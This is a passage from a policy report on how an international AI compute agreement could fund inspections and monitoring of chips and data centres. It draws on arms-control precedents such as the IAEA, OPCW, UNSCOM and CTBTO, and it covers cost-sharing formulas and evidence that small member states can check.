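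Collecting the money was harder than the size of the bills would suggest. The OPCW paid its inspectors first and invoiced the possessor states afterwards, and some of them paid late or disputed the bills. In 2001 and 2002, late reimbursements and over-optimistic budgets left the organisation so short of cash that it cut back its inspections. A body that depends on a few large possessors for part of its income can run short of cash when their finance ministries are slow, even if those governments are rich and intend to pay.

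Some possessors could not pay. The United States paid to destroy Albania's 16 tonnes, and several Western governments helped Russia build its destruction plants. The hardest case was Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, during a civil war, with about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and told the OPCW that it could not pay to destroy them. Insisting that Syria pay would have left the chemicals in a war zone, so the Executive Council turned to voluntary contributions. Governments put about €50 million into a trust fund for the destruction work. Denmark and Norway provided cargo ships, the United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals aboard one of its ships, and plants in several countries dealt with the rest.

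That was clearly the right decision for Syria's neighbours, but it depended on other governments being willing to pay at short notice, and the Syrian case attracted more attention than most budget shortfalls do. A treaty that charges possessors needs a reserve for those who cannot pay, and should specify in advance who funds it.

The United States destroyed the last of the declared chemical weapons stockpiles in July 2023, which ended the OPCW's income from verifying their destruction. The OPCW still needs its laboratory and trained inspectors, and all its members now pay for them through the general budget.

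### What frozen budgets do to inspections

The amount a formula raises depends on the total that members agree to divide. In 1985 the Geneva Group, the largest contributors to the UN system, called for "zero real growth" at the IAEA, meaning that the budget would rise only with inflation. Members have kept to this since, with occasional exceptions.

The work kept growing, and in 1990 the agency's staff expected it to grow further. Assuming no major change in the agency's inspection agreements, they projected that inspection days would rise by 26% between 1991 and 2000, from 10,900 to 13,700, and costs by 15%. Costs would rise more slowly because some, such as management and development, hardly change with the number of inspections. Even so, a budget frozen at the 1991 level in real terms would have fallen 13% short of projected costs by 2000.

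Members have not always raised the budget enough to cover inflation. When prices jumped in 2022, the IAEA needed an 11.6% increase for 2023 to keep its budget level in real terms, according to Mayhew and Kirsten. Members approved 6.6%, which left it with about 4.5% less than it needed. The proposed total of members' contributions rose by 13%, from the €389.1 million that the IAEA calculated for 2021 to €439.0 million for 2026, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a fifth.

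The limit has done some good by forcing the agency to look for savings, and several outside reviews have praised the agency's efficiency. Cameras and sensors that send data to Vienna reduced the need for visits, saving an estimated 277 inspection days in 2010. Inspectors also began to visit countries less often once the agency had concluded that all nuclear material there was in peaceful use.

But the agency put off spending that no one would miss in any single year. Findlay reports that the agency's laboratories outside Vienna deteriorated until they no longer met its own recommendations on safety and security. It could not afford wide-area environmental sampling, a way to look for undeclared nuclear sites. It spent about 0.6% of its budget on staff training, compared with around 1% at many other UN bodies. An AI inspectorate would suffer from such neglect sooner, because its technical knowledge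 would be out of date within a year or two.

Voluntary contributions filled part of the gap. In its 2024–2025 plans, the IAEA expected only 57% of its funds to come from the regular budget. Mayhew and Kirsten note that the regular budget must pay for inspections, but members can voluntarily fund research, equipment development and training, and 23 of them run programmes to support safeguards.

Donors usually choose what their money is for, and their priorities may not match the agency's. They can also stop giving. The agency can offer only one-year contracts for posts that depend on donations, and Findlay says it has lost many good candidates as a result. It sought €20.6 million in donations to renovate its laboratories for farming and medical research, but by July 2015, a month after its target date, it had raised only €8.3 million.

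Voluntary funding can also make the body's findings less credible. If three rich members pay for the analysts who study a particular non-party, that non-party will say they bought the result, and small members will have no easy way to tell whether this is true. Voluntary money is safer when it pays for buildings and training than when it influences which states are monitored.

Developing countries have also insisted that spending on safeguards stay roughly in balance with spending on technical help. Shea found that any increase in the safeguards budget had to take this into account, which makes extra inspections more expensive than they look. The same bargaining could arise under an AI treaty that promised its members access to computing power.

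### How the two formulas compare

| Test | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Spares small members | Yes. Sierra Leone pays about €1,500 a year for safeguards | Yes, unless the small member has chemical weapons |
| Charges those who create the work | Only by accident, where rich states also have many nuclear plants | Yes for chemical weapons, no for the chemical industry |
| Grows with the workload | No. Members negotiate the total separately and hold it down | In part. Bills to possessors rise and fall with the work |
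| Survives politically | Yes, though removing an outdated discount took decades | Yes, with exceptions for states that could not pay |

The IAEA formula looks better for small states. Its worst flaw is that the budget does not grow with the workload, but this comes more from the politics around the formula than from the formula itself. Members of an AI agreement could deal with this by writing a growth rule into the treaty. For example, the budget could rise automatically with the number of sites under inspection unless two-thirds of members voted against it. Without such a rule, if the number of sites worth inspecting tripled every year, as it might if algorithms keep improving, inspectors on a frozen budget would have a third as much time per site after one year and a ninth after two.

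The more important limitation of the OPCW rule here is that possessors pay only because they have joined the convention and accepted its terms, so non-parties cannot be billed. The rule can be used to fund inspections of members' own chips, but members still need another way to share the cost of monitoring outsiders.

### Charging by chips held

AI chips are more concentrated than nuclear plants. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large clusters they identified, and China about 15%. Their dataset covered only part of the world's computing power, but it is enough for an illustration.

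Suppose 150 states have joined, including both powers, and watching the other 43 costs $286 million a year, as in the earlier example with deliberately high prices. Suppose also that inspecting the members costs $200 million, somewhat more than the IAEA's safeguards budget. Together, the members have 20 million H100-equivalents. The table compares three ways of dividing the $486 million. The third column of figures is for the small state with one large data centre, assuming 24,000 H100-equivalents and a rate of 0.01%. The last column is for a state with no chips, at the minimum rate of 0.001%.

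| Rule | United States | China | State with one data centre | State with no chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at IAEA base rates | $121.5 million | $93.5 million | $48,600 | $4,860 |
| Everything by chips held | $364.5 million | $72.9 million | $583,200 | nothing |
| Outsiders at base rates, members' inspections by chips | $221.5 million | $85.0 million | $268,600 | $2,860 |

If the budget were charged by chips, states without any, which is most of them, would pay nothing. The state with one data centre would pay $583,200, much more than under the IAEA formula but only about a tenth of the $6 million that the site brings in. Spread over all the members' chips, the charge comes to about $24 per H100-equivalent. Each of these cost around $31,000 in 2025, so few owners would hide a chip or move it abroad to avoid the charge.

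The main objection is to the American share, which would triple compared with the IAEA formula while China's would fall. The US Congress seems unlikely to vote for that. An inspectorate that got 75% of its money from one government would also have to stop work whenever that government paid late. The IAEA limits any member's base rate to 25%, which protects both the agency and the payer.

The mixed rule in the last row is a better compromise. The United States would pay 46% of the total, which is still a great deal, but less than the half it would pay if it and China split the budget equally under the MIRI team's draft. States without chips would pay a small amount towards monitoring outsiders, which would give them some standing to ask how the money is spent. Inspected states would pay for the inspections, roughly in proportion to the work they cause.

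A chip charge needs careful definitions, and most of the nuclear objections have a close equivalent:

- **Chips held or chips used.** Idle chips still need watching, like Japan's idle reactors, so the charge should apply to chips held.
- **Chips or visits.** The OPCW charges for the actual cost of its inspections. If an AI inspectorate did this, a $10,000 visit to a university with 40 H100s would cost $250 per chip, while the same visit to a site with 24,000 chips would cost about 40 cents per chip. A flat charge per chip is much easier on small owners.
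- **Host or owner.** The chips in a small state often belong to a foreign company. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a precedent for charging someone other than the host, as a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory has to pay for their destruction. Japan pays for the weapons its army left in China. If an AI treaty charged the owner's home state in the same way, the small state with one data centre would pay only $28,600 under the mixed rule.

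The last rule works only if the owner's home state is a member. If it is not, the host has to either pay or recover the money from the company, and should settle this in the data centre's contract before joining.

Members could also collect the money when chips are sold, which would avoid the OPCW's trouble with late reimbursements. Shea suggested a similar approach for nuclear exports, in which the price of a reactor would include the safeguards equipment. A 1% charge on a $31,250 chip is about $313, so sales of 640,000 such chips would raise the $200 million needed for inspecting members. That many chips would fill about eight data centres the size of Horinger, the site in Inner Mongolia. Because so few companies make advanced chips, members would have few taxpayers to deal with. Non-parties that were still allowed to buy chips would pay the charge too.

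A charge on chip sales would not reach smuggled chips or those that a non-party made for itself. It would also raise nothing from the non-parties that cost most to watch, because the coalition would be refusing to sell to them. Income would fall if the agreement slowed the production of new chips, while the old ones would still need inspecting. A sales charge could pay for setting up the inspectorate in its first years, and a yearly charge on chips held could take over as sales fell.

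## Funding the monitoring of a state that refuses or breaks an agreement

Iraq is the clearest modern case of a state paying to be monitored against its will. From 1996 to 2003 it sold oil under United Nations control, and a fixed share of the proceeds went to weapons inspectors. The other close precedents for monitoring a non-party are Iran, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel. Their monitoring was funded by the members of a standing organisation or by a few governments that volunteered the money.

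### Inspecting Iraq on gifts and loans

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the terms, which let inspectors go anywhere without notice, but then obstructed the inspectors for years. In February 1993, Iraqi officials threatened to shoot down a UNSCOM helicopter during an inspection.

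The Council also made Iraq liable for the whole cost. Iraq paid nothing and rejected two resolutions that would have let it sell oil to cover the bill. UNSCOM had no assessed contributions to fall back on, so it lived on gifts and loans. The United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) lists the cash it had received by the middle of 1993:

| Source | $ million |
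|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 31.7 |
| United States (half of it a loan) | 4.0 |
| Japan (all of it a loan) | 2.5 |
| Kuwait | 1.0 |
| Britain | 0.2 |
| Others | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **42.4** |

Saudi Arabia gave three-quarters of the money. The Deseret News column *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993), citing unnamed sources, attributed this partly to gratitude for the coalition's protection in 1991 and partly to fear of Iraq's weapons. Saudi Arabia was within range of the missiles UNSCOM was destroying, so it had its own reason to pay in addition to the benefit it shared with everyone else.

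Even so, UNSCOM nearly ran out of money. It had spent almost $40 million by the end of May 1993 and needed another $38 million by December. About half of that $38 million was for a contract to remove used nuclear fuel from Iraq, which had to be paid first from any new income, so inspections would get only what was left. Germany also regarded $10 million of its earlier air support as an advance, and repaying that and the loans would have brought UNSCOM's shortfall for the year to about $50 million.

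The cash figures leave out most of what governments gave. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million by the end of 1996 and had received aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice that. The total was roughly $360 million, or a little over $60 million a year. In 1993 UNSCOM's own budget paid for only about a third of its 140 posts, and governments lent the other staff for 3 to 12 months at a time. American U-2 spy planes had flown 141 missions for it by June 1993. Britain contributed staff and equipment worth about £1 million a year, but a minister told Parliament that it made no direct financial contribution (Hansard, 1996).

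By April 1997, UNSCOM and the IAEA had sent 188 inspection missions to Iraq, at a cash cost of around $700,000 each. An American end-use check costs $5,000 to $10,000. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a mission could visit several sites over a week or more, and the Iraq figure includes the cost of destroying weapons and removing nuclear fuel. But inspecting a country that resists clearly costs far more than inspecting one that wants to keep buying chips.

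### Paying inspectors from Iraqi oil

The Security Council began to collect Iraq's money in October 1992, when it ordered governments that held frozen Iraqi oil revenue to transfer it to a UN escrow account. Steady income came only in December 1996, more than five and a half years after the ceasefire, once Iraq had agreed to the oil-for-food programme. The programme let Iraq export oil if the buyers paid into a UN account, which was used mainly to buy food and medicine.

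UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC received 0.8% of the oil money according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, or more exactly 0.751% according to the United Nations' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006). Because it had its own income, UNMOVIC could employ its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

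The inspectors' income depended on Iraq's oil sales, regardless of how much work there was. Iraq sold $9.6 billion of oil in one six-month phase of the programme and $4.6 billion in another about 18 months later, so the inspectors' 0.751% share would have fallen from $72 million to $34 million. The money also didn't get them into Iraq. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab that Iraq had refused all UNMOVIC inspections for nearly three years. The inspectors were never short of money while they waited in New York. Oil sales in the six phases that roughly match that period came to $39 billion, and their share would have been about $290 million.

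The inspectors left Iraq again in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and oil-for-food ended that year. UN News' *Annan to make Iraqi funds available for development, UN arrears* reported that the account still held so much money in 2005 that Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed moving $220 million out of it. Most would go to Iraq's development fund, and about $20 million would cover its unpaid UN dues.

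Iraq's new government objected to paying for inspectors who had nothing to inspect. The Washington Times (2005) put UNMOVIC's spending at $1 million a month. The following year, Iraq's foreign minister complained of an expected $25 million for 2006 in a letter attached to Annan's *Letter dated 4 December 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006). The lower figure fits the accounts better, because the balance fell from about $121 million in June 2005 to about $106 million in December 2006, or around $11 million a year before interest. Only the Security Council could stop the spending, and it did not close UNMOVIC until June 2007.

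An AI treaty that made a state pay for its own monitoring would need a rule for returning unspent money and a date when the charge would end unless members renewed it.

### Iran and the cost of extra inspections

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the IAEA was already inspecting it under an ordinary safeguards agreement. As concern about its nuclear programme grew, the agency's spending there rose from €3.1 million in 2009 to €12.5 million in 2014. Findlay reports that only Japan cost more that year. Around 50 people worked on Iran.

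Some of the increase came from an interim deal that Iran made with six powers and the European Union in November 2013. The IAEA agreed to monitor Iran's compliance and asked its members for donations to cover the work. By August 2015 the agency needed €800,000 a month for this, and the donations were due to run out at the end of September.

The full nuclear deal of July 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA estimated that the additional monitoring would cost €9.2 million a year, including about €3 million for an agreement giving inspectors wider access. Its head did not ask to raise members' assessed contributions for 2016, so donations had to pay for the extra work through the end of that year. Members later moved part of the cost into the regular budget. The sums were small for governments that had spent years negotiating the deal, and Findlay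 correctly expected donors such as the European Union and Japan to prevent a financial crisis.

Staff were harder to replace. The IAEA let its Iran team pick the best inspectors and analysts from other departments, and was notoriously slow to recruit replacements. Other countries' inspections probably suffered, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Donors could pay for inspections only while Iran allowed them, and the arrangement broke down for reasons unrelated to money. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. Iran withdrew the wider access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later that year, but at the start of 2026 they still had no access to the bombed enrichment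 plants and could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### North Korea from the outside

North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Since then the agency has studied satellite images and kept staff and equipment ready to return. Findlay's figures for North Korea, and for Syria, where the IAEA was investigating a suspected secret reactor, show what happened to spending when inspectors could not get in:

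| State | 2009, € million | 2014, € million | Access in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 3.1 | 12.5 | Regular inspections |
| North Korea | 1.9 | 1.0 | None |
| Syria | 0.75 | 0.19 | Very little, because of the civil war |

In 2014 the IAEA spent a thirteenth as much on monitoring North Korea as on monitoring Iran, although North Korea already had nuclear weapons and Iran did not. Inspectors and the equipment they install are expensive, and the agency could use neither in North Korea. Members of an AI agreement may likewise spend little on monitoring a non-party because there is little they can do, so they should not take a low bill as a sign that the state is harmless.

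From 2009, the Security Council had a Panel of Experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea. The panel, which eventually had eight members, investigated smuggling, arms sales and banking. It relied heavily on information from governments, along with shipping records and satellite images. It cost a few million dollars a year, which all UN members paid through the regular budget.

The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024, soon after the panel had begun looking into reports that Russia was receiving North Korean arms, Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April. Its funding had been as secure as UN funding gets, but a single state that disliked its work could still shut the panel down.

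In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. These eleven governments provide the staff and intelligence, and no other country has to contribute. In 2025 the team published reports on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and on its hacking. Russia cannot veto the team, but it has no authority from the Security Council, and governments outside the group have no duty to answer its questions. Critics can also dismiss its reports more easily than the UN panel's, because all eleven governments are American allies or close partners.

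### Inspections in states that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) reports that the IAEA still applies safeguards in all three. The agency inspects only the facilities and materials listed in its agreements with each country, which do not cover weapons programmes.

These governments accepted inspections because foreign suppliers would not otherwise sell them nuclear equipment. India agreed to open more of its civilian plants to inspectors after 2008, when the main exporting countries lifted their restrictions on nuclear trade with it. Inspections in India cost the IAEA an estimated €2.7 million in 2014.

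IAEA members pay for this monitoring through the safeguards part of the agency's regular budget. India, Pakistan and Israel are members even though they are outside the NPT, so they contribute too, but their assessed shares are small and other countries pay for most of the inspections.

This is the most useful precedent for a non-party that hosts a large data centre. A government that rejects an AI agreement might still allow inspectors into one site in return for new chips. The coalition would learn what was happening there, but it would still have to look for undeclared clusters from outside and stop members' companies from selling chips without requiring inspections. If inspections at such a site cost $300,000 a year, the members would probably benefit from paying for them, since an owner charged for them might look for chips elsewhere.

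### When each source of money is available

| Who pays | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The watched state | Legal power over its revenue, and control of the money in practice | Slow to start, and income does not follow the work |
| All members, by assessment | A standing body with a mandate and an agreed budget | Slow to grow when a crisis begins |
| A few willing states | Governments that feel directly threatened | Money can stop at any time |

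Charging Iraq for its own monitoring depended on unusual conditions. The Security Council could bind every country, Iraq had just lost a war, and most of its income came from oil, which is bulky and easy to trace. Germany had also been defeated when the Treaty of Versailles charged it for the Allied commissions that supervised its disarmament after 1918.

The Council could not do the same to the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, because each has a veto. They can also use it to protect their allies, as Russia did for North Korea. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, the Council could not charge it for monitoring or order other states to help.

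Governments can seize some foreign money without the UN Security Council's approval. The European Union froze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 and has since used the profits from them to help Ukraine. An AI coalition could try something similar with a rich non-party, but other countries might then move their reserves elsewhere. This approach would make little sense against most outsiders, since a poor state with no chips has few reserves and has done nothing wrong.

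Assessed contributions are better suited to routine monitoring that lasts decades, but donors can add money for a crisis without persuading all 178 IAEA members to change the budget. In 2022, a small number of donors gave the agency $118.5 million in cash across all its programmes.

Another possibility is to ask the state that benefits most to pay. From 1991 to 2003, UN observers monitored the border between Iraq and Kuwait. According to United Nations accounts, members' assessments provided $374 million for the mission, and voluntary cash contributions, nearly all from Kuwait, provided $338 million. An AI agreement would have fewer obvious candidates, because the danger from a banned training run would not be limited to neighboring states.

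### What small states paid and what say they had

Small states paid almost nothing in these cases. In 2014 the IAEA's costs for Iran, North Korea, Syria and India came to €16.3 million. Even if the regular budget had covered all of it, a member assessed at 0.001% would have paid €163. UNSCOM did not bill small states. Kuwait, which is small but rich, gave it $1 million, and Bahrain hosted its field office. By 1993, 33 governments had lent it staff, equipment or services, but none of the poorest countries had done so.

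The Security Council required all governments, including those of small states, to share relevant information with UNSCOM. From October 1996 they also had to report exports to Iraq of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Iraq had to report the same imports, and inspectors could then find the goods, tag them and compare the two declarations. A country that exported none of these goods had nothing to report. An AI agreement could require the same of members that sell or re-export chips, which would cost a typical small member very little.

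Financial contributions did not reliably bring influence. UNSCOM had 21 commissioners from as many countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Venezuela, but none from Saudi Arabia or Kuwait. The Secretary-General chose UNMOVIC's chairman and 16 commissioners, and the chairman had to consult the commissioners on his written reports to the Council. Iraqi oil revenue paid for all of UNMOVIC's work, so no donor could claim a seat.

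The Security Council made the important decisions. Cuba voted against Resolution 687, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. They had votes because they were temporary members of the Council at the time, regardless of what they had paid. In the IAEA, small states vote on the budget in the General Conference but often have no seat on the Board. None of the eleven members of the sanctions team for North Korea is small in the sense used here, and no one else has a formal role in it.

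A small state that wants influence over how an AI coalition monitors outsiders should ask for a vote or a seat guaranteed by the treaty, because the few thousand dollars it could offer would not buy one. It should be especially wary of a system that relies on a few willing governments, because it would pay nothing but have no right to see the evidence or question the conclusions.

### From one state to ninety-three

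Each of these arrangements was designed for one country, but an AI agreement might begin with more than a hundred non-parties. The worked budget included 93. Monitoring all of them as the IAEA monitored North Korea in 2014 would cost about €90 million a year. Inspecting all of them would cost €1.2 billion if each cost as much as Iran, and nearly $6 billion if each cost as much as UNSCOM's work, including donated help. Most would not need such monitoring, because 80 of the 93 have no significant stock of chips.

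The example budget allowed up to $30 million a year for one suspected state. UNSCOM's annual cash spending reached about the same amount in the mid-1990s, not adjusted for inflation and not counting the staff and aircraft it was lent. The budget is therefore too low for a suspected state that lets inspectors in and then obstructs them. It is more realistic for a state that keeps them out, because members would have fewer ways to spend the money.

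An AI inspectorate would run short of skilled people before it ran short of money. The IAEA had about 250 inspectors worldwide when around 50 people were working on Iran. Ten such cases at once would need about 500 people, and an AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

Checks on so many countries would also be hard to fund with donations. Saudi Arabia paid for inspections in Iraq because Iraq threatened it, and European governments paid for inspections in Iran because they had helped to make the deal. Few governments would volunteer to pay for annual checks on 80 countries that have never done anything suspicious. Members would have to fund those checks by assessment, while donors could pay for extra work on the one or two states that worried them.

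The IAEA's experience also suggests setting money aside before a crisis starts. Findlay recommends a permanent emergency fund so that the agency does not have to appeal for donations each time. If an AI coalition wanted a $30 million reserve, enough to watch one suspected state for a year, a small member with a 0.01% share would owe $3,000, and would owe it again only after the coalition had spent the reserve.

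## Giving small members evidence they can check

A seat on a council is little use to a government that cannot tell whether the accusations it hears there are true. States without intelligence services have had four ways to learn about other countries' weapons: jointly owned sensors, shared observation flights, intelligence that large states pass to an inspectorate, and satellite images that anyone can buy. These methods differ in cost, but it matters more whether they work on a country that has not joined the agreement.

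### A network that all members own

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion. It opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The signatories built its monitoring network anyway, through the CTBTO, a provisional organisation in Vienna. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 it had 293 certified stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

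Most of the stations record vibrations in the ground. Others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, or filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. The vibrations from an explosion reach different stations at different times, so analysts can work out where it happened. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another, and the recordings usually differ enough for analysts to tell which occurred. If radioactive xenon later leaks out, detecting it confirms that the explosion was nuclear.

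North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network recorded all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first test was very small and the network was little more than half built, yet 22 seismic stations detected it, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada, over 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon. The third test, in 2013, was recorded by 94 seismic stations. Members had a first estimate of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it. Xenon evidence is less dependable. The network found none after the 2009 test, and took 55 days to find any after the 2013 test.

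Seismic monitoring works on states outside the treaty because seismic waves cross borders. The stations are in countries that agreed to host them, and North Korea could not block the waves or make the hosts switch off their instruments. It could have refused an inspection, but nobody needed one to know that a large explosion had taken place.

The organisation's budget was $139.3 million in 2025 and is the same for 2026. A small member assessed at the UN's minimum rate would owe about $1,400 of that a year. The budget falls between the low and high estimates given earlier for monitoring 93 states outside an AI agreement. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts total funding since 1997 at about $3.15 billion, of which around 80% went to verification. Installing and upgrading stations cost $558 million, or less than $2 million for each station in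 place.

A small signatory to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gets the same monitoring data as the United States. Monitoring stations send their recordings to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, where analysts compile lists of events, and every signatory can get both the recordings and the lists. The organisation leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that doubts the analysts can give the recordings to its own seismologists, or to a university, and have them repeat the analysis.

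Many governments have nobody to do that, so since 2022 the organisation has run a programme to help every signatory set up a national data centre. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive a centre and delivered equipment to 19. It also supplies free software for examining the recordings. Somalia set up a centre in 2025 and Djibouti had equipment installed, although neither had joined the Biological Weapons Convention by April 2026. Evidently, governments that neglect one treaty will still accept practical help under another. It is less clear whether they use the equipment, and the organisation is still interviewing the centres' staff to find out.

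The data also has civilian uses. Cuba and Peru signed agreements in 2025 to use it for tsunami warnings, bringing the number of such agreements to 22. A ministry is more likely to keep paying a seismologist whose work is also useful when no one is testing nuclear weapons.

The nuclear test-ban treaty makes host countries pay to run its 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the main ones, and the CTBTO acknowledges that many developing countries struggle to pay. In 2025, donations from Italy and the European Union restored data from two Indonesian stations (CTBTO, 2025). An AI coalition that asks small members to host equipment should pay to maintain it from the common budget.

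### What a data centre gives off

AI training produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. A training run uses electricity, gives off heat and sends data between chips, but instruments in a neighbouring country would pick up none of this. A satellite can detect some of the heat, but not what the chips are being used for.

Commercial records are the nearest thing to a signal that crosses borders. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network modelled partly on the test-ban system. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with automatic reports that data centres send voluntarily. It is designed for members of a treaty, and only two of these four sources would work on a non-party. Members can get export records and cloud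 data from companies on their own territory. Grid data and voluntary reports would have to come from the non-party itself.

Export records also come from far fewer places than seismic recordings do. If an American company says that it sold no chips to a certain country, a small member cannot check with 88 other hosts. But it could compare the chip designer's sales with the factory's output in Taiwan and the memory makers' deliveries in Korea, because false records in one country would not match honest records in the others. The treaty would have to give every member those totals, with company secrets removed. Even complete records would not cover smuggled chips or chips that a non-party made for itself.

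### Sharing aircraft and photographs

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year and could make up to the same number. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice, and the observed state could put its own people on board.

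Several rules helped small members. States could form a group and share a quota, as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did. Those three and seven others, including Portugal and Greece, jointly owned a pod of cameras that fitted a military transport plane. The observing state normally paid for a flight. Members split the small budget of the treaty's consultative commission in Vienna on a fixed scale, with the largest paying most. After a flight, any other member could buy copies of the images for roughly what it cost to make them, so Luxembourg could get photographs of a Russian airbase without owning an aircraft.

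Large members still spent a good deal. Germany set aside about €60 million in 2015 for its own aircraft. By then, commercial satellites could take pictures about as sharp as the treaty's 30-centimetre limit allowed. The flights' remaining advantage was that every member knew where the pictures came from and that nobody had altered them.

Members made more than 1,500 flights before the United States and Russia left. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The treaty still has 32 members, but it no longer covers Russia, the country most of them wanted to photograph.

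An AI coalition could borrow the Open Skies Treaty's rules on paying for images and copying them. A few small members could commission satellite images together, and any other member could get copies at very little cost. The treaty's own flights could never have covered a non-party, because a flight needs the consent of the state below.

### Handing intelligence to inspectors

Large states can also share what they know with an inspectorate that reports to everyone. Small members pay almost nothing beyond their dues, and the reports can cover states outside the agreement. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the inspectorate can check the information it receives.

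The IAEA compares intelligence about a state with that state's declarations, earlier inspection results, trade records and satellite images that the agency buys itself. It then questions the state and, if it can, visits and takes samples. In 1992 its samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste, and the agency showed them to its Board in a closed session in February 1993. The Board includes small states, which could see for themselves why the agency wanted to inspect the sites. North Korea refused the inspection and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it later suspended that decision.

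In 2011 the agency said that more than ten member states had given it information about possible work on a nuclear weapon in Iran. It judged the material credible overall because it came from several independent sources, was consistent, and matched what inspectors had found. Iran complained for years that it could not answer accusations based on documents it had not seen, and some of the states that supplied the documents had forbidden the agency to hand over copies.

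States that supply intelligence also choose when to share it. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, but the United States did not give the IAEA its evidence that the building had been a reactor until April 2008. Inspectors arrived that June, after Syria had cleared the site. They found traces of uranium, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

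The inspections in Iraq did the most damage to trust in this method. In 1999 the press revealed that American officials had used UNSCOM, the first UN inspectorate there, as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. Hans Blix therefore ran its successor, UNMOVIC, on the rule that it could receive intelligence but not share any. In November 2002 the Security Council asked all states to give the inspectors any information they had, including suggestions of sites to visit. UNMOVIC made more than 700 inspections in less than four months. Blix later said that inspectors had found very little at the suggested sites, and no banned weapons.

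On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite photographs that he said were of Iraqis clearing chemical weapons out of a depot before inspectors came. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine. In early March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

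Angola, Cameroon and Guinea were temporary members of the Security Council at the time, and the United States and Britain wanted their votes for a second resolution. None of the three had satellites to check Powell's photographs, and the inspectors were their only independent source. The inspectors' doubts about the Niger documents and the depot were justified. The inspectors had done their job of testing intelligence, but they could not stop a government that had already decided to act. Since then, states that hear such claims have had good reason to ask what the inspectors think.

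### What two analysts can confirm

A small state can now use commercial satellite images as well as inspectors' reports. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute searched such images and found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in western China. A few weeks later an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami. The Pentagon later confirmed that China was building large silo fields. A decade or two earlier, probably only a major intelligence service could have made these discoveries.

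Searching a desert takes time and skill, but checking someone else's claim is much easier. If the coalition says that a non-party has built a large data centre and gives the coordinates, a small team only has to buy the right picture. The table shows how much the team could confirm that way.

| Claim about a non-party | Could two analysts check it from images? |
|---|---|
| There is a large data centre at these coordinates | Yes |
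| The site has grown since last year | Yes, from new buildings, cooling units and substations |
| It holds about 80,000 H100-equivalents | Roughly, if they can guess which chips the owner bought |
| A named foreign company rents it | No, though company announcements may help |
| It is training a banned model | No |

The last claim is the most likely to lead to sanctions or worse, and images cannot show whether it is true. But a team would have some reason to take the other claims seriously if it found the first three accurate, and very good reason to doubt them if it found an empty field.

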